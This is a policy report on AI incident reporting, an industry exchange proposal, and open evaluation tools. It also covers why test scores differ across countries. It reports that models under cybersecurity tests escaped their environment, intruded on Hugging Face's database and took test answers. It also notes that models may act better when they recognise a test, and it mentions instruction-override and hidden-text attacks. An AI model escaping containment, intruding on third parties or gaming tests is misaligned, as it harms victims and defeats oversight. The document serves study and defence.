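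Near misses are harder to get reported because they leave no victim to complain. If exposure would cost a company $1 million but has a 1% chance of happening, staying silent has an expected cost of $10,000. A few days of legal review could cost more than that, so reporting has to be almost free.

### How US aviation protects people who report

The best-known attempt to make it safer for people to report problems is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, funds the system, but reports go to the space agency NASA, which runs it and has no power to punish pilots.

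In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's license, describes filing a report after flying through the corner of a controlled zone. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, and Accascina thought the controller had allowed it. Nothing happened, but the same misunderstanding could cause a collision on a busier day.

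TinyFish's newsletter article *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) describes the protection for pilots who file safety reports with NASA. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the report and sends the pilot proof of filing. If the pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA waives the penalty. The protection excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. Pilots and others have filed more than a million reports, and the system has never exposed a reporter's identity. Individual reports stay confidential, but anyone can read the anonymized database and a regular bulletin of lessons.

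This arrangement would be hard to apply to AI companies. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace has probably shown up on a controller's radar and may well be caught, so the pilot has a good reason to file a report. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, points out that a body overseeing AI has no equivalent of radar and would depend on what companies volunteer.

Removing names also protects a pilot better than it would protect an AI developer. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a few technical details could identify one. The FAA's waiver covers only the FAA's penalties. An AI company may worry more about a lawsuit from the victim, which no regulator can waive.

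### The testing incidents of mid-2026

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in to its systems. The intruders were OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test. *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had obtained solutions to the test from Hugging Face's production database. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI's team contacted them.

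Anthropic and Meta had separate incidents. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports what the companies involved disclosed:

- OpenAI said its models had left their test environment, broken into another company's servers and stolen confidential information. It plans to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely, and aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behavior within 30 minutes.
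- In the Anthropic and Meta cases, test environments had inadvertently given models access to real systems.
- Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers, had misconfigured some evaluations so that models could reach the internet. It said it was working with others in the industry on new standards.

Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* that the incidents at all three companies involved the same outside vendor. The vendor did not necessarily cause all three, since OpenAI described an escape and the other two cases involved access that people had mistakenly left open.

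Even so, the incidents show a risk that the usual arguments for third-party testing leave out. A vendor that works for several developers can repeat the same mistake in each developer's tests. If it notices the mistake while working for one client, a confidentiality agreement may keep it from warning the others. Those harmed, such as Hugging Face and its users, never agreed to take part in a test.

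Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argues that testers can only measure what a model can do by coming as close as possible to the real threat, and that some models may need controlled access to online environments. Irregular has a commercial interest in realistic tests, but the argument has merit, because a model that looks harmless in an artificial network may not be harmless in a real one. It is therefore not obvious that every test should be sealed off from the internet, but any access should be controlled, and someone other than the vendor should probably check the controls.

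Flores also says that Anthropic searched its own logs for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its case. If so, one company's disclosure led another to discover a problem it already had. That is a strong argument for sharing, and a worrying sign that much goes unnoticed. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told Bloomberg there may be victims nobody knows about.

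### What the SAFE draft asks companies to report

The chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open-source security tools for AI, on July 27, about a week after the Hugging Face incident became public. On August 4, the Alliance invited comments on a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. The Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects, cites the aviation reporting system as a model. It describes that system as a way to respond to flight accidents, although the system's protection does not cover accidents.

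Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) summarizes the events that members would agree to report. They cover cases in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorization;
- breaches confidential information;
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorized.

Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company would have to report a break-in even if its model had treated the target as part of a simulation. This rule fits the incidents of mid-2026 well, because no one would have to argue about whether a model had treated its target as real.

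Members would also report certain near misses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects these to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

SAFE focuses on security, so it would do little to help the pharmacist who found the wrong painkiller dose. If the chatbot's developer found the same fault in its own logs, the fault would not fit any of the three kinds of event above.

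After an incident, members would have to preserve evidence such as prompts, the agent's actions, its permissions and any human approvals. The software that connects a model to its tools can record everything the agent does, and Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares it to an aircraft's flight recorder. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) adds that investigators would ask whether an outside partner, such as an evaluation company, had undermined controls the member relied on. In the mid-2026 cases, that question would have led them to the testing vendor.

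SAFE would then look for recurring failures and turn them into advice or reusable tests. To keep agents from reaching real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking internet connections by default, listing the targets an agent may contact, and stopping the agent automatically when its permissions are unclear.

The Linux Foundation says that no single vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings. Under that principle, a company whose system failed could not veto the lessons SAFE drew from the failure. The company would still write its own public report and could shape the first impression of the failure.

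### An invented incident, day by day

Suppose the developer of Alder hires a testing company to measure how well an Alder agent can attack computer networks. On March 4, 2027, an engineer reads the logs and finds that two days earlier the agent entered a dental supplier's real server and copied a list of the clinics that buy from the supplier.

The table uses the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive report from the draft, on the assumption that each period starts when the engineer finds the problem.

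| Deadline | Step | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible, so ideally Thursday, March 4 | Notify the affected organization | The supplier learns that the agent entered its server and copied the list |
| 72 hours: Sunday, March 7 | Notify customers of a credible data exposure | The clinics learn that their details are on the list |
| Four business days: Wednesday, March 10 | Send SAFE a first confidential report | SAFE learns what the agent did, which safeguards failed and who ran the test |
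| 30 days: Saturday, April 3 | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate | The public learns the basic facts |
| 90 days: Wednesday, June 2 | Give an update on repairs | SAFE, presumably, learns what the developer has fixed |

The developer has no dealings with the clinics, so the supplier will probably have to warn them. The supplier can't do that until the developer explains exactly what the agent copied. If the developer waits until Saturday evening to call, the supplier will have only part of Sunday to warn the clinics.

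Now suppose the developer of Birch uses the same testing company, and in the same week a Birch agent tries to contact a real server. A firewall blocks it, so no outsider would notice. The first report alone would look like one developer's bad luck. But if Birch's developer also reports its near miss, SAFE has two reports by mid-March that name the same testing company, and it can warn that company's other clients weeks before the public hears anything.

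An exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints", quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, weakens the 30-day deadline. If the dental supplier sues on March 20, the developer's lawyers will almost certainly advise it to publish nothing, and a lawsuit can last for years. The exception would then apply most often to the incidents that did the most harm. It would help to set a fixed limit on each delay and have someone outside the company decide on extensions.

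A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers a problem also gives the company no reason to look for problems. If the engineer had never opened the logs, the developer would not have missed any deadline.

### Would companies take part?

A company that reports to SAFE gets no legal protection in return. The draft leaves the rights of regulators and affected parties intact, and TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* concludes that a victim's lawyers could demand the records a member kept for SAFE. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, which may be true of the companies that have joined. Security teams already exchange information about attackers, but a company that shares details of an attack on its network is usually the victim, while a company reporting to SAFE would often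 be describing how its own agent harmed someone else.

Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies the kind of immunity pilots get, and full immunity would be unfair to the dental supplier. A narrower law might be acceptable. It could bar courts from using the company's report to SAFE as evidence, while leaving the underlying logs available to the victim. Reporting would then leave the company no worse off in a lawsuit than if it had stayed silent.

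SAFE also has no means of enforcement. The Linux Foundation presents it as a system for learning rather than for blame or enforcement, so a member that didn't report a problem would risk little more than embarrassment. Companies that don't join would have no duties under it.

The most important developers haven't joined. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent when the Alliance launched with nearly 40 companies. By early August it had more than 120 members, including Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, but the longer list of founding partners in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* still doesn't include those three or Meta. The testing incidents of mid-2026 involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so SAFE would not have obliged those developers to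 report them. Hugging Face is a member and could have reported the intrusion as its victim, but it could not have supplied OpenAI's logs.

One reason for the absences may be that the Alliance also campaigns for open models. In its launch announcement, NVIDIA asks policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on them. It says closed AI tools refused to help Hugging Face analyze the attack because they could not tell defenders from attackers, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, instead. According to The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company decided not to join because of concern about people turning open-weight models into weapons. Companies with either view of open models can benefit from hearing about a faulty test setup, so SAFE would probably attract more developers if they could join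 it without joining the Alliance.

The Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on September 2, which gives it a more neutral host than NVIDIA. The move did not change its membership, and The Stack noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were still missing. In September, the Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so companies could discuss the proposal but had no working exchange to send reports to.

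Accascina's main objection is that large technology companies would define what counts as an incident, while governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". No international public institution has the role that NASA has in aviation. Accascina compares this with the management of internet addresses. The US government began handing that work to a private body in 1998, but the arrangement did not gain broad international legitimacy until 2016. Accascina wants bodies such as the OECD and the UN to help write SAFE's categories and distribute its lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports. This would require little of the founders, and it is easier to do before the pilot phase than after companies have built their software around the first categories.

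Accascina also proposes a default of keeping the reports confidential and publishing the lessons, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone can review. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers, but it would not decide alone whether publication is safe. Small developers and users of open models would gain most from this rule, since few of them will ever be members.

Other proposals would make some reports compulsory. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls for companies to report certain incidents to an independent outside body, alongside voluntary reporting. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of a US database suggests requiring reports only for severe events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure,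 and leaving near misses voluntary. That division makes sense because severe events often have victims or witnesses who can expose a company that fails to report them. Nobody outside Birch's developer could have known about the blocked connection, so a legal duty to report it would have been almost impossible to enforce.

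## What testing software do third-party testers share?

The pharmacist could type questions about children's doses into the chatbot by hand, but finding a rare flaw can take hundreds of tries, and others couldn't easily repeat the work. Testing software sends the questions automatically, scores the answers and records everything. Much of it is free and open source, so a university, a government institute and a company can all run the same test.

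### How Inspect works

In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released its own testing software, Inspect. Inspect calls each test a task. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide, a task has three main parts:

- The dataset is a list of questions. Each comes with a target, which is either the right answer or instructions for grading.
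- The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model. The simplest solver sends the question and collects the reply. Others ask the model to reason step by step, hold a longer conversation or let the model use tools.
- The scorer marks the answer, for example by comparing it with the target or by asking a second model to grade it.

The tester names the model in the command that starts the test. By changing that name, they can run the same task on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or on an open-weight model on their own computer.

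Every run leaves a log, even if it is interrupted, so testers should check that the run finished before they use the results. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* page, the log includes the task, the model, the settings, the overall results, any errors, and each question with its answer and score.

### A small test, from question to score

Suppose the pharmacist writes 200 questions that parents might ask about children of different ages and weights. One question is, "My daughter is four and has a fever. How much of this painkiller can she have?" The target is an instruction to the grader to pass an answer that gives a suitable children's dose or asks for the child's weight, and to fail one that gives the adult dose. The solver sends each question in a new conversation, and a second model grades the answers.

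The chatbot fails 24 of the 200 questions, or 12%. These questions are only a sample of what parents might ask, so the result has a margin of error. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.5 points, so the true failure rate is probably between 7.5% and 16.5%.

That margin does not cover mistakes by the grader. If the grader wrongly failed 3% of good answers and missed 10% of bad ones, a measured rate of 12% would mean a true rate of about 10%. The pharmacist can estimate the grader's error rates by marking some of the answers by hand.

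Now suppose the developer changes the chatbot, the pharmacist repeats the test, and 14 answers fail, or 7%. Someone who sees only the two percentages can't rule out luck, because the drop is 5 points with a margin of 5.7. The logs provide better evidence because they show each question's result in both runs. In this example, 12 questions went from fail to pass and 2 went from pass to fail. If the change had made no real difference, each of those 14 questions would have been equally likely to move in either direction, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the improvement is probably real.

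### Inspect and four other tools

| Tool | Purpose | Maintainer | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Build and run almost any kind of test | UK AI Security Institute | MIT |
| Project Moonshot | Run ready-made tests and red teaming on models and applications | AI Verify Foundation, set up by Singapore's government | Apache 2.0 |
| garak | Scan a model for known kinds of weakness | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 |
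| Petri | Use AI agents to look for bad behavior in long conversations | Meridian Labs, a nonprofit | MIT |
| HELM | Compare many models on standard tests | Stanford University | Apache 2.0 |

Both licenses let anyone use, change and redistribute the software, including for profit.

Inspect has well-documented users outside the government that built it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo said Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another evaluator, built its cloud testing platform on Inspect. The institute says other governments also use Inspect, but does not name them.

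Petri began at Anthropic, which has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). The UK institute has also used it in research (Anthropic, *Petri 2.0*, 2026). Other developers may find Petri easier to trust now that Anthropic, a competitor, has handed it to Meridian Labs.

DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* page explains how companies can import garak's results into DefectDojo, a program that security teams use to track vulnerabilities. Moonshot would suit the pharmacist because it can test whole applications, and the wrong dose might come from the product maker's hidden instructions rather than the model itself.

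### What sharing saves, and what it cannot supply

A tester who uses Inspect can choose from more than 200 ready-made tests in a companion collection, Inspect Evals. Allaire, in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, says the institute created the collection with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it. On its *inspect-evals 0.30.0* page, the nonprofit asks anyone who finds a fault in a test to upload logs that demonstrate it.

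Sharing tests also helps testers check whether a flaw transfers between models. Once the pharmacist has published the dose test, another tester can run it on Alder, Birch and Cedar for little more than the cost of the models' answers. This is much easier than reproducing the flaw from a written description.

The software around a test is also expensive to build. Testers need a safe place to run model-written code, a record of their calls to each developer's service, and computers to run open-weight models. The UK institute says most teams build all this from scratch, and its playbook describes its own approach. After the testing incidents of mid-2026, well-checked isolation software may be the most valuable part to share.

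However, testers who use the same test also repeat its mistakes. If the grading instructions mark a wrong dose as correct, ten laboratories can run the test and all wrongly conclude that the chatbot is safe. A second, independently written test would provide better evidence than another run of the first.

Shared software also leaves testers short of several things:

- Access. Inspect can question a closed model only through an account, which the developer can suspend. It cannot show the tester filters or instructions that the developer keeps hidden.
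- Money. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, gathered more than 200,000 test results and estimate that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That excludes tests of AI agents, which cost far more.
- Expert judgment. Someone has to know the right dose for a four-year-old. Some problems also never show up in a model's answers. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose interviewing the people who build, use and are affected by a system, as well as examining its results.
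- Private test questions. Anyone can read the questions in a public collection, including developers, so testers who need secret ones have to write their own.

### Common formats for results

Each testing tool stores its results in its own way. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI safety tools often duplicate one another and do not work together. This makes scores hard to compare. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, which scored 63.7 on a widely used knowledge test in one report and 48.8 in another that used different testing software.

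Batzner and colleagues designed a common format, also called Every Eval Ever, to make such differences visible. Each record lists who ran the test and whether they were the developer or an outsider. It also lists which model they tested, how they reached it, what settings they used, and whether a high score is good or bad. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers. Converters translate logs from Inspect, HELM and another popular tool, lm-eval-harness, into the format, and a public collection on the website Hugging Face stores the results. The collection would keep both LLaMA scores, and readers could find the reason for the gap in the records.

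Converting test results to a common format cannot restore information that nobody recorded. By May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 31 original formats, but most of the results came from research papers and lacked important details. For 98% of them, the service the tester used to reach the model was unknown. Averaged across the 31 formats, only 23% of results included the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

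Batzner and colleagues also showed why the individual answers matter. They reran 14 HELM tests on three models and compared the answers with HELM's published records:

- In one test, the two runs had used different questions, because a change in the data software had reordered the rows.
- In another, the published answers from one model were blank and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers.
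- In a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores matched, which fits ordinary randomness.

Someone who saw only the overall scores might have taken the blank answers for a weakness in the model.

Other projects have started to use the format. The developers of Drupal, a program for building websites, chose it for their AI tests, according to Drupal's *[Layer 2] Cross-project result envelope tracking (every_eval_ever 0.2.2 + additional_details)*. The format works best for text tests of a single model and only partly covers images, human ratings and groups of agents. A rival, OpenEval, organizes results by question instead of by run.

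### Can a failed test become a flaw report?

Software can turn test results into entries for AVID, the public database of AI vulnerabilities. Majumdar and Raj's *AVID Announces the Inspect AI connector, contributes Bias Benchmarks* describes a converter that reads an Inspect log and copies the model's details, the scores and the source of the questions into an AVID report. A single command does the same for a garak scan, according to garak's *report (AVID)* page. AVID added 277 reports in a 2026 update, some of them from these two tools, according to Majumdar's *What's New in AVID*.

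These converters do not write the standard flaw report that FLARE-AI uses. Longpre and colleagues say FLARE-AI reports can be translated to and from AVID's format, so a test log could in principle become a FLARE-AI report in two steps. The result would still be incomplete. This table compares the report's six required fields and two useful optional ones with a typical Inspect log:

| Field in the flaw report | Is it in the log? | What the pharmacist would add |
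|---|---|---|
| Reporter | No | A name or pseudonym |
| System | Partly | The product and how the pharmacist reached it |
| Time | Yes | Nothing |
| Type of flaw | No | A category from FLARE-AI's list |
| Description | Partly | A summary of what the failures have in common |
| Kinds of impact | No | Possible physical harm to children |
| Evidence (optional) | Yes | A few typical failures |
| Publication plans (optional) | No | Whether and when the flaw will become public |

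Scans with garak come closer to matching FLARE-AI on the type of flaw, because garak labels its tests with categories from several lists, including one from OWASP, whose lists FLARE-AI also uses. Names of systems are harder to match. A model may appear as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" in one log and "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" in another, and only the second name identifies the exact version.

No converter can determine whether a result is a flaw. The log records that 12% of answers failed, but a person has to judge whether that breaks a policy and how serious it is. DefectDojo bases the severity of a garak finding largely on the score from garak's automatic detector. This helps with sorting, but the detector may assign high confidence to a trivial output and low confidence to a dangerous one.

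Converting every failed question into its own report would also add to the large number of reports that developers and coordinators already receive. It would be better to send one report for each pattern of failures, with the log attached. AVID encourages this by ranking reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. Reports based on one or a few examples rank lowest, so a report based on the pharmacist's 200 questions would rank above one based on a single screenshot.

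### Do public tests leak into training data?

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include published tests. A model that has seen the pharmacist's questions could answer them correctly and still give the adult dose when a parent words the question differently.

Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the method and keeping some questions secret. Suppose the pharmacist had randomly chosen 100 of the 200 questions to publish. A year later, a new version of the chatbot fails 4 of the public questions and 14 of the secret ones. The gap is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, which suggests that the model has learned the public questions without learning the general rule.

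When test questions are kept secret, other people cannot check them. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes a compromise from Canada's AI safety institute, in which evaluators would be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive details, such as questions about biological weapons.

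Test questions are also hard to keep private when a tester sends them to a hosted model, because they pass through the developer's computers and the tester has to rely on the developer not to train on them. Testers can avoid this problem by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test, even if it has never seen the questions. Anthropic describes an add-on for Petri called Dish, which makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software from the real product. Outside testers can benefit fully only if the developer shares the instructions and software.

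### Do open attack tools help attackers?

Anyone can download garak, including people who want to break into a chatbot. François and colleagues respond to this concern by citing a CISA comment about ordinary security software. CISA said most security experts believe open tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get such tools anyway.

The comparison is convincing for scanners that look for well-known weaknesses. An attacker gains little from a list of familiar tricks, but a small company that cannot afford a team of specialists can use the scanner to check whether its chatbot is vulnerable to them. The comparison is weaker for new attacks, because it depends on defenders being able to fix the flaws that the tools find, and in AI models they often cannot.

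Testers can publish testing software without publishing every attack they discover with it. They could report a new attack privately, like any other serious flaw, and add it to the public scanner only when doing so would help defenders more than attackers.

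## When can a test done in one country be relied on in another?

Suppose an institute in Singapore runs the pharmacist's dose test and finds that the chatbot fails 12% of the time. Parents in Canada use the same chatbot, so a Canadian regulator could accept that figure, repeat the test or ignore it. Governments have no system for recognizing each other's AI tests, so the regulator has to judge for itself whether the model, settings and grading match what it needs to know. Joint tests between countries show that they often don't match.

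### What the International Network does

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and later renamed it and focused on the science of measurement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates it in 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records that members agree tests should be repeatable in principle, but have not settled what evaluators should keep secret or how flexible report templates should be.

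Members of the Network test models together, compare methods and publish guidance. The guidance does not require members to accept each other's results, developers to hand over models, or anyone to fix flaws that a test reveals.

### Why three institutes got three scores

In late 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4% for the US, 94.8% for the UK and 89.9% for Singapore. The US institute estimated its own uncertainty at half a point, so chance could hardly explain its 6.5-point gap with Singapore.

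The institutes had written down their settings, which narrows the search:

| Recorded setting | US and Singapore compared | Could it explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Both used Llama 3.1 405B | Only if they ran different versions of it |
| Prompt | Both showed the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step | Probably not |
| Limit on answer length | Different | Yes, because a model cut off in mid-reasoning never gives its answer |
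| Rule for finding the answer in the text | Different | Yes, because a program that expects "42" may miss "42.00" |

The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that the length limit and the answer-finding rule had caused the differences. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Without the logs, a reader might have concluded that Singapore had a worse copy of the model.

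A second test, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. The UK scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7, and this time nobody had made a mistake. The UK gave the model basic instructions and no examples, Singapore added four examples, and the US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions. The UK score is closer to what a casual user would get, while the US score is closer to what the model can do with skilled prompting. A regulator has to know which of the two a foreign score represents before using it.

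### How much language and grading matter

The second joint exercise, which ran until early 2025, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but the gap depended on the type of harm, so an English result is a poor substitute for a test in the language people use. In Japan's own tests, attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

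A third model graded the answers, and people checked its grades. They disagreed with the grades on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. In one French test, the prompt included an instruction to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The grading model marked the secret as safe, even though the reply contained the password.

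Human reviewers also judged similar answers differently. When two answers described ways to disable copyright protection, the French reviewer thought the details were usable instructions and the English reviewer did not. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada and found that some prompts no longer tested for misuse in that legal and cultural setting.

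Grading AI agents was harder still. The Network tested them in its third exercise, published in July 2025. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents tasks that could lead to fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Depending on the language, one agent behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks and the other in 14% to 35%. One grading model's grades differed from people's in 15% to 36% of cases, and another's in 23% to 41%.

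Disagreement on that scale can make a score almost useless. Suppose a grading model passes 40% of an agent's runs but disagrees with people on 30% of all runs. The true pass rate would be 10% if the model wrongly passed every disputed run, and 70% if it wrongly failed every one. A regulator abroad should ask how many results people checked and whether the model erred toward passing or failing runs.

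### Why tests of agents are hard to repeat

In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia varied one setting at a time while two models attempted hacking puzzles. Changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, made one model perform worse but not the other. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and write barely improved performance.

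The results depended a good deal on chance. Given ten attempts at each of 79 puzzles, one model solved 45 of the puzzles on some attempts and failed them on others. Two institutes using identical settings could therefore get different results on many puzzles if each ran the model only once per puzzle. The uncertainty in the overall score shrank over the first five attempts and then leveled off, so five attempts per puzzle is a reasonable starting point.

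Test results from Singapore and South Korea showed a larger gap, which chance does not explain. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the two countries' institutes tested the same three models on 12 routine tasks, such as scheduling a meeting without revealing confidential notes. They used the same grading criteria and grading model, but each built its own testing software.

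On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model met every requirement in 35 of Singapore's 60 runs (58.3%) and 21 of Korea's 60 (35.0%). With that many runs, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 17 points, and this gap was 23.3. The other two models' scores differed by less than four points between the countries, so the larger gap probably comes from how this one model responded to the two setups.

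Nearly all of the difference was in whether the agent did the job correctly. In 100% of Singapore's runs and 98.3% of Korea's, it met every safety requirement that applied. That agreement is encouraging, but an agent that gives up early may never reach the step where it could leak something. In Korea's runs, 5.5% of the safety checks did not apply, compared with none in Singapore's.

The settings that the institutes recorded suggest three possible causes:

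- In Singapore's setup, the agent talked directly to a simulated user. In Korea's, it had to call a tool to ask the user a question, and a model that seldom used the tool would miss information.
- Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. One step can produce several messages, so the limits are not equivalent.
- Korea connected the agent to some live services, while Singapore used local copies or imitations.

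Baek and colleagues do not attribute the gap to any one of these explanations. The limits are the least likely cause, since no run of these tasks reached them in either country. Korea could test the first explanation by letting the agent talk directly to the user and changing nothing else.

### What the July 2026 guidance recommends

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guidance, completed in July 2026, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. Its main steps are:

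1. Define the objective. Decide why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose a valid test. Check that it measures that ability, that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model has probably not trained on it.
3. Fix the scoring. Use the same criteria and graders for every model, and compare automatic grades with human ones on a sample.
4. Draw out the model's full ability. Adjust prompts and settings until the model performs at the level the objective calls for, and record each change.
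5. Keep the logs. Save the model's answers and the grader's decisions, along with the model version, hosting service, code version and settings.

Evaluators may change the prompts from model to model, but not the scoring, because a prompt that suits one model can confuse another. But an evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions will end up with an inflated score. The guidance therefore suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust prompts and the rest only for the final result. This makes the results of small tests less precise. If the pharmacist adjusted prompts on 150 of the 200 questions, only 50 would remain, and the margin of error on a 12% failure rate would double from about 4.5 percentage points to 9.

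The hosting service matters because two services can run the same model with different memory limits or degrees of compression. Nearly all the published results that Batzner and colleagues collected omit the hosting service. The guidance advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

For more detail, the Network often refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, a guide to automated testing that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as an initial public draft in 2026. The guide goes further than the Network on some questions about agents, such as how to design the software around them and how to isolate them from other systems.

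### What the guidance leaves out

The Network's guidance does not cover:

- red teaming;
- tests of AI agents;
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- assessments that need an expert in the subject;
- studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task;
- open-world evaluations, an emerging type of test;
- building new tests, or interpreting the results of any test.

These exclusions cover much of what people put in flaw reports. For example, the researcher's hidden-text attack is red teaming of an agent, and the pharmacist wrote a new test of how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer. If either report arrived from another country, the guidance would help the recipient check the records but offer no agreed method for judging the finding.

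The Network says many of its recommendations also apply to agents, and the UK AI Security Institute reports that members will give agents particular attention in their next guidance. Red teaming will be harder to standardize because the result depends on the tester's skill and imagination.

A report of a successful attack is easier to rely on in another country than a report that no attack worked. If testers in Singapore report hidden text that hijacked a chatbot in 14 of 50 sessions, testers in Canada can try the same text on the same version. If the Singapore testers find no successful attack, the Canadian testers learn only that one team failed with the methods it tried.

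### What a test report should disclose

Canada's AI safety institute sets out what readers need to know in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry. At a minimum, the institute wants evaluators to state:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents;
- what they measured, how they measured it and why they chose that method;
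- the model version, settings and prompts;
- the uncertainty and limits of the result;
- any conflict of interest, such as a relationship with the developer.

The institute gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its true score on similar questions could plausibly be between 74% and 89%, so another model that scores 87% is not necessarily better.

Evaluators should withhold three things from the public: questions with dangerous content, such as how to make a weapon; attack methods that would help malicious users; and enough of the test questions to keep developers from training on the test. The institute thinks evaluators have to withhold a large share of the questions, because a developer can use published ones to generate many more like them. Evaluators can publish how they wrote and checked the dangerous questions instead of the questions themselves, perhaps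 with invented examples.

This secrecy makes it harder for another country to verify a result. The Canadian approach is to vary the detail by audience. The public gets enough to understand the finding, developers get enough to fix the problem, and trusted bodies, such as governments and the Network's members, can receive sensitive material under controls. One member could then repeat another's secret test, but a regulator in a country outside the Network might see only the public summary.

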